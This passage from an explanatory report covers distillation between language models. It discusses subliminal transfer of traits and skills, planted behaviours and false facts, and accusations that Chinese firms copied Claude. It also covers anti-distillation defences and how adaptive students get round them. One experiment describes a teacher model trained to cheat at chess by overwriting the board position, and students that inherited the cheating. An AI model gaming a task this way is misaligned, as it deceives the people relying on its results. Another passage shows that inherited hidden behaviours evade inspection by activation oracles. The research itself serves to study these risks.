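| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
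| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur when teacher and student have different starting weights, but it is usually very weak. The percentages also depend on which training settings the researchers tried. Some versions of a model passed on a preference well as teachers but acquired one poorly as students, and others did the reverse.

In these small models, part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, drawn according to the teacher's frequencies, so the order no longer carried information. The Pythia students still acquired the preference 40 to 92% as strongly as before, and the OLMo students 5 to 36%. In earlier studies of chat models, similar changes removed most of the effect.

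Training data may carry a trait even if the student doesn't pick it up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the system prompt that would make an untrained model most likely to write a given set of number lists. In theory, this is the teacher's prompt, because the average loss is lowest when the model's output distribution matches the teacher's. Their method found a prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while most of the older methods they tried never did.

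The search also worked on some lists from which a student had learned no preference. When Hu and colleagues then trained only the student's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model, some students that had shown no effect acquired the preference. Their data had therefore contained the trait, even though the usual training had not transferred it.

On-policy distillation can also pass on traits, and in Tang's experiments it did so more consistently and with less training. The teacher scored every possible next token, and the researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal. Repeatedly using a few hundred different texts produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000.

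The teacher gave words related to its favourite animal a higher probability even where they didn't fit. This partly explains the transfer, since the student could learn the preference from those probabilities. When Tang's team removed animal names from the loss, the transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear.

### Skills and conditional behaviour

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can also produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill could pass to a student in the same way. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 general instructions. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original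 model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

When training changed only the added weights in both models' attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, the student scored 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. The student closed 48% of the gap without any examples of the task.

They also tested two kinds of behaviour with number lists:

- One teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Its student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names.
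- Another teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students.

For both behaviours, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which people copying a commercial model usually can't get. In the study's hardest task, the teacher had learned to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38%, while those of a student trained on the text alone explained none. Letter counting, however, could be learned from the text alone.

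Subliminal learning is therefore probably a small risk for an outsider who trains a different base model on answers from GPT or Claude. It matters much more to a company that trains one version of a model on another version's output. However, Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between model families when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Ordinary prose can contain subtle hints that a filter misses, and a different model may be able to learn from their meaning.

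### Planted behaviours and false facts

Traits that are visible in the teacher's answers can pass to a student with a different base model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using models of about a billion parameters. They trained each teacher to have one of three harmless oddities: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of military subjects. They then trained 96 students on the teachers' answers, each with a different base model from its teacher's to avoid subliminal learning.

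The table shows three of these students. Each started as an OLMo model, and its teacher was a Gemma model trained on example conversations. The first three numeric columns give the share of answers that showed the behaviour on prompts about the relevant subject.

| Behaviour | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Student after, on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | 3.2% | 28.7% | 30.6% | 0.5% |
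| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The students match their teachers so closely because the researchers adjusted the training until they did. The researchers also required that the behaviour stay rare on other subjects. The table therefore shows that a student can copy both a behaviour and the situations in which it occurs, but not how fully it would copy them in ordinary distillation.

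Behaviours that students inherited from a teacher were harder to find inside the model than behaviours trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles, language models trained to describe what is happening inside another model. A separate model identified the behaviour from these descriptions 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on it, but only 16.3% of the time for students, even though both showed the behaviour about equally often.

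The researchers suggest that direct training leaves traces because it uses unnatural text about a single subject, while a student sees the behaviour only within a teacher's normal answers. Although all the students had trained on ordinary answers, the success rate depended on how their teachers had been trained. It was 28.9% when the teachers had learned from example conversations and 5.6% when they had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A developer who inspects only the finished student could therefore miss a behaviour that would have been easier to find in the teacher.

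The baking experiment also shows that students can inherit factual errors. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) had already found something similar in image classifiers. Distillation could raise average accuracy while making the student worse on categories with few examples, because the student copied and amplified the teacher's errors there. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), which studies statistical prediction in general, adds that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent errors even with abundant data.

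This seems to conflict with the finding that students learn mathematics almost as well from wrong solutions as from correct ones. The consistency of the errors probably explains the difference. A slip in a long solution is usually specific to one problem, so the student is unlikely to repeat it elsewhere. A teacher with a false belief about baking repeats it in much the same form whenever the subject comes up, so training on more of its answers only reinforces the error.

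## Whether developers can close the gap by copying commercial models

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a broad imitation of ChatGPT would need a far larger and more varied training set than theirs. Several Chinese companies now seem to have collected one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes later campaigns by seven companies:

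| Company | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September statement | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
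| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

The largest training set in the 2023 study had 150 million tokens. Anthropic counts exchanges instead of tokens. If exchanges average 1,000 tokens, the 16 million in the February statement would come to 16 billion tokens, over 100 times as much as in 2023. The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, which would come to 190 billion tokens. The true averages could be several times higher, because programming sessions are often long. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share in the February statement would only equal the 2023 set.

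These counts overstate the amount of training text. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning the company had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for training models.

The companies' requests were also narrower than those of the 2023 imitators. According to Anthropic, the first three campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. The campaigns look more like very large-scale versions of task-specific imitation, a method that had worked fairly well even in 2023.

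Data volume is probably no longer the main obstacle, since student models have made large gains from far fewer answers than this. For the same reason, the size of a campaign is a poor measure of how much the copier gained. A company that has collected 20 million good answers may get very little from the next 20 million.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, take the strongest position. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its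 cost. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes data costs.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. That is weak support, since a company might collect answers on this scale simply because they are cheap. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. They can't have contributed to the original R1, though they may have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

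Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It uses this claim to defend US limits on chip exports, arguing that rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove the limits have failed, and that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the limits, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Just Security reports that OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. The same article argues that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

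Some of the evidence comes from Chinese sources. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread, without relying on an American company's records. It doesn't measure how much the resulting models gained.

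None of the three companies accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed published its article on the accusations. In June, AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic described Alibaba's campaign as the largest known one against it. Alibaba did not reply in time to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in that newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a standard technique across the industry and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate but objects to its covert use on another company's models, so Tian's argument doesn't answer the accusation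 about fraudulent accounts.

Other analysts' explanations give copying a smaller role or none. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) credits companies such as DeepSeek with innovation, the use of open-source work and skill at adopting techniques from American and domestic rivals. It also mentions government investment and a growing supply of talented researchers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which Chinese companies release cheap open models, many people adopt them, and their use leads to further improvements. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. These explanations are compatible with large-scale distillation, and neither source estimates how much each factor contributed.

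Access to chips also matters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing capacity abroad. If Moonshot could close most of the gap by training on Claude's answers, which takes fairly little computation, losing those chips should delay its releases less than that.

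The closest thing to a natural experiment is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, points out that Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation, and that several smaller companies it did accuse had since overtaken ByteDance's models. This would be expected if copying helped a lot, but ByteDance is a single company, and its rivals differ from it in staff, strategy and much else. It is also not public how strictly ByteDance's researchers followed the ban.

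### The comparison nobody has published

The disclosures show roughly how often the companies queried Claude and which skills they wanted, but not how much any model improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than the companies had collected produced large gains in programming, reasoning and agentic tasks in its own experiments, but it gives no figures.

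A controlled experiment could measure the gain. Someone would take three copies of one base model and train them on the same prompts with the same amount of computation:

- one on correct answers from the developer's own earlier model
- one on answers from the best open model available
- one on answers from the commercial model

Tests on new tasks would show how much the commercial model's answers added. The comparison needs a copy trained on its own output, because a model can gain a great deal that way, as GPT-3 did in the Self-Instruct experiment. It also needs a copy trained on an open teacher's answers, because a developer who couldn't use Claude would probably use an open teacher. The experimenters should repeat the tests after reinforcement learning, since the student that was best after fine-tuning is often no longer the best.

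In the nearest published result, Allouah and colleagues found that a student model learned about as much from a small open model as from three commercial ones. This suggests that the commercial model might teach little more than an open one. However, that student was tiny and the problems were fairly easy. A large student learning long programming tasks might benefit much more from a stronger teacher.

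Users' impressions of the accused companies' services are also unreliable evidence. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model. If so, some users' opinions of Kimi were based on Claude's answers.

### Why a copier usually trails

There is no reason to expect a student that only imitates its teacher to become better than it, and the student usually closes only part of the gap, as DeepSeek's students did. A developer that copies a model also has to wait until the teacher is available, and by the time it has collected answers and trained on them, the teacher's developer may have a better model.

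A simple model shows how these effects combine. Let g be the number of points by which the teacher improves with each release, c the share of the gap that the copier closes each time, and o the number of points that the copier then adds through its own work. If the copier was d points behind after the last round, the new release puts it d + g behind. Copying leaves 1 − c of that distance, and the copier's own work removes another o points. The distance stops changing from one round to the next when

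$$d=(1-c)(d+g)-o \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\frac{(1-c)\,g-o}{c}$$

Suppose the teacher gains 10 points with each release and the copier then closes 80% of the gap. If the copier does nothing else, it ends every round 2.5 points behind. If it also gains 2 points per round through its own work, it ends level. If it gains 3, it ends each round 1.25 points ahead, then falls 8.75 points behind at the next release.

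In this example, a copier needs to improve only a fifth as fast as the teacher to catch up with the latest public model. But it catches up only temporarily, and it would fall behind permanently if it lost access to the teacher and kept improving at its own slower rate. The calculation is crude, because c probably changes from one release to the next and the copier's own progress may depend on what it has copied.

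### How a student can pass its teacher

A better base model can gain more from the same answers, as LLaMA 2 did in arithmetic. If a student had better pretraining than its teacher, it may already contain facts and methods that the teacher lacks, and fine-tuning can train it to use them.

Using several teachers can help even if the student never matches any of them in their best subject. Suppose one teacher scores 80 in programming and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. A student that starts at 40 in both and closes 90% of the gap to the better teacher in each will reach 76 in both. It scores below the better teacher in each subject, but its average is 6 points higher than either teacher's. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a similar strategy, in which the Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. In practice, the gain may be small. Yun and colleagues'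 student only just beat its three teachers.

Reinforcement learning after distillation lets the student surpass its teacher, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have written them. The commercial model can supply these rewards by grading answers instead of writing them for the student to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way can find solutions that its grader wouldn't have found, as long as the grader grades them correctly.

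Moonshot's Kimi K3 may combine several of these routes. DW reported in July 2026 that it rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train it. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, and pretraining a large model generally takes months, so Fable 5's output can hardly have influenced more than the last stages of K3's training. Most of K3's ability must have come from other sources, such as Moonshot's own pretraining and reinforcement learning, or earlier teachers. Similar benchmark scores don't mean the two models are equally good at other work.

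### Terms of use and sanctions

Providers' first defence is their terms of service. OpenAI's terms already barred customers from using its models to build competitors in 2023, and Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude broke both its terms of service and its ban on use in China. A customer that breaks such terms can lose its account, but distillation itself is not illegal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The line between improper copying and normal industry practice is also hard to draw, an issue Fortune (2026) raised about the February accusations.

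Stan reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened harsher penalties in July 2026, warning that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them.

### Making the answers less useful

Providers also try to make their answers less useful as training text, for example by withholding the full reasoning. Anthropic admits that some attempts to obtain Claude's full reasoning succeeded, and it has since added further protections. It hasn't published any measurement of how much these protections reduce a student's gain. Experiments by Allouah and colleagues showed that replacing the reasoning with a summary doesn't prevent copying.

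A provider can also change the text itself. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, using a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. Antidistillation sampling, which other researchers had developed, estimates how each possible next token would affect the proxy's training and steers the teacher away from the most helpful ones. The second method, Product-of-Experts, is simpler. It mixes the teacher's probabilities p_T with the proxy's probabilities p_S:

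$$p_{\text{released}}(y_t)\;\propto\;p_T(y_t)^{1-\gamma}\;p_S(y_t)^{\gamma}$$

γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "Check" a probability of 0.8 and "Therefore" 0.2, while the proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With γ at 0.65, the teacher writes "Check" only 40% of the time. The defence changes the teacher's output most where the teacher differs most from a weak model, which is also where a student has the most to learn.

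A student can fight back by giving some answers more weight than others. The adaptive student in these experiments checks which training examples push its weights in a direction that also lowers its loss on held-out problems, and it learns mainly from those. It largely ignores bad examples, such as one in which the text broke down into endless repetitions of the word "raiding". The table compares it with an ordinary student that weights all answers equally:

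| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Teacher's generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

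Antidistillation sampling lowers the ordinary student's GSM8K score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as the teacher's own score falls. It would therefore give the provider little protection while making answers slower and slightly worse for honest customers, unless the provider could reliably tell them apart from copiers. The adaptive student only reweighted the answers it already had, which helped much more than deleting garbled ones. A real copier could probably do better still by requesting new answers.

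Hiding nearly all of the working does seem to be effective. Allouah and colleagues also examined another team's method, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning before release. Its developers had reported that it cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% without making the teacher less accurate. But in the rewritten training set they published, the median length of the reasoning had fallen from 240 words to 2. The student learned little because hardly any explanation was left, and a customer would also have too little to check the answer.

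Even a good defence may only lead developers to copy a different model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, gave up when Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers moved to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls.
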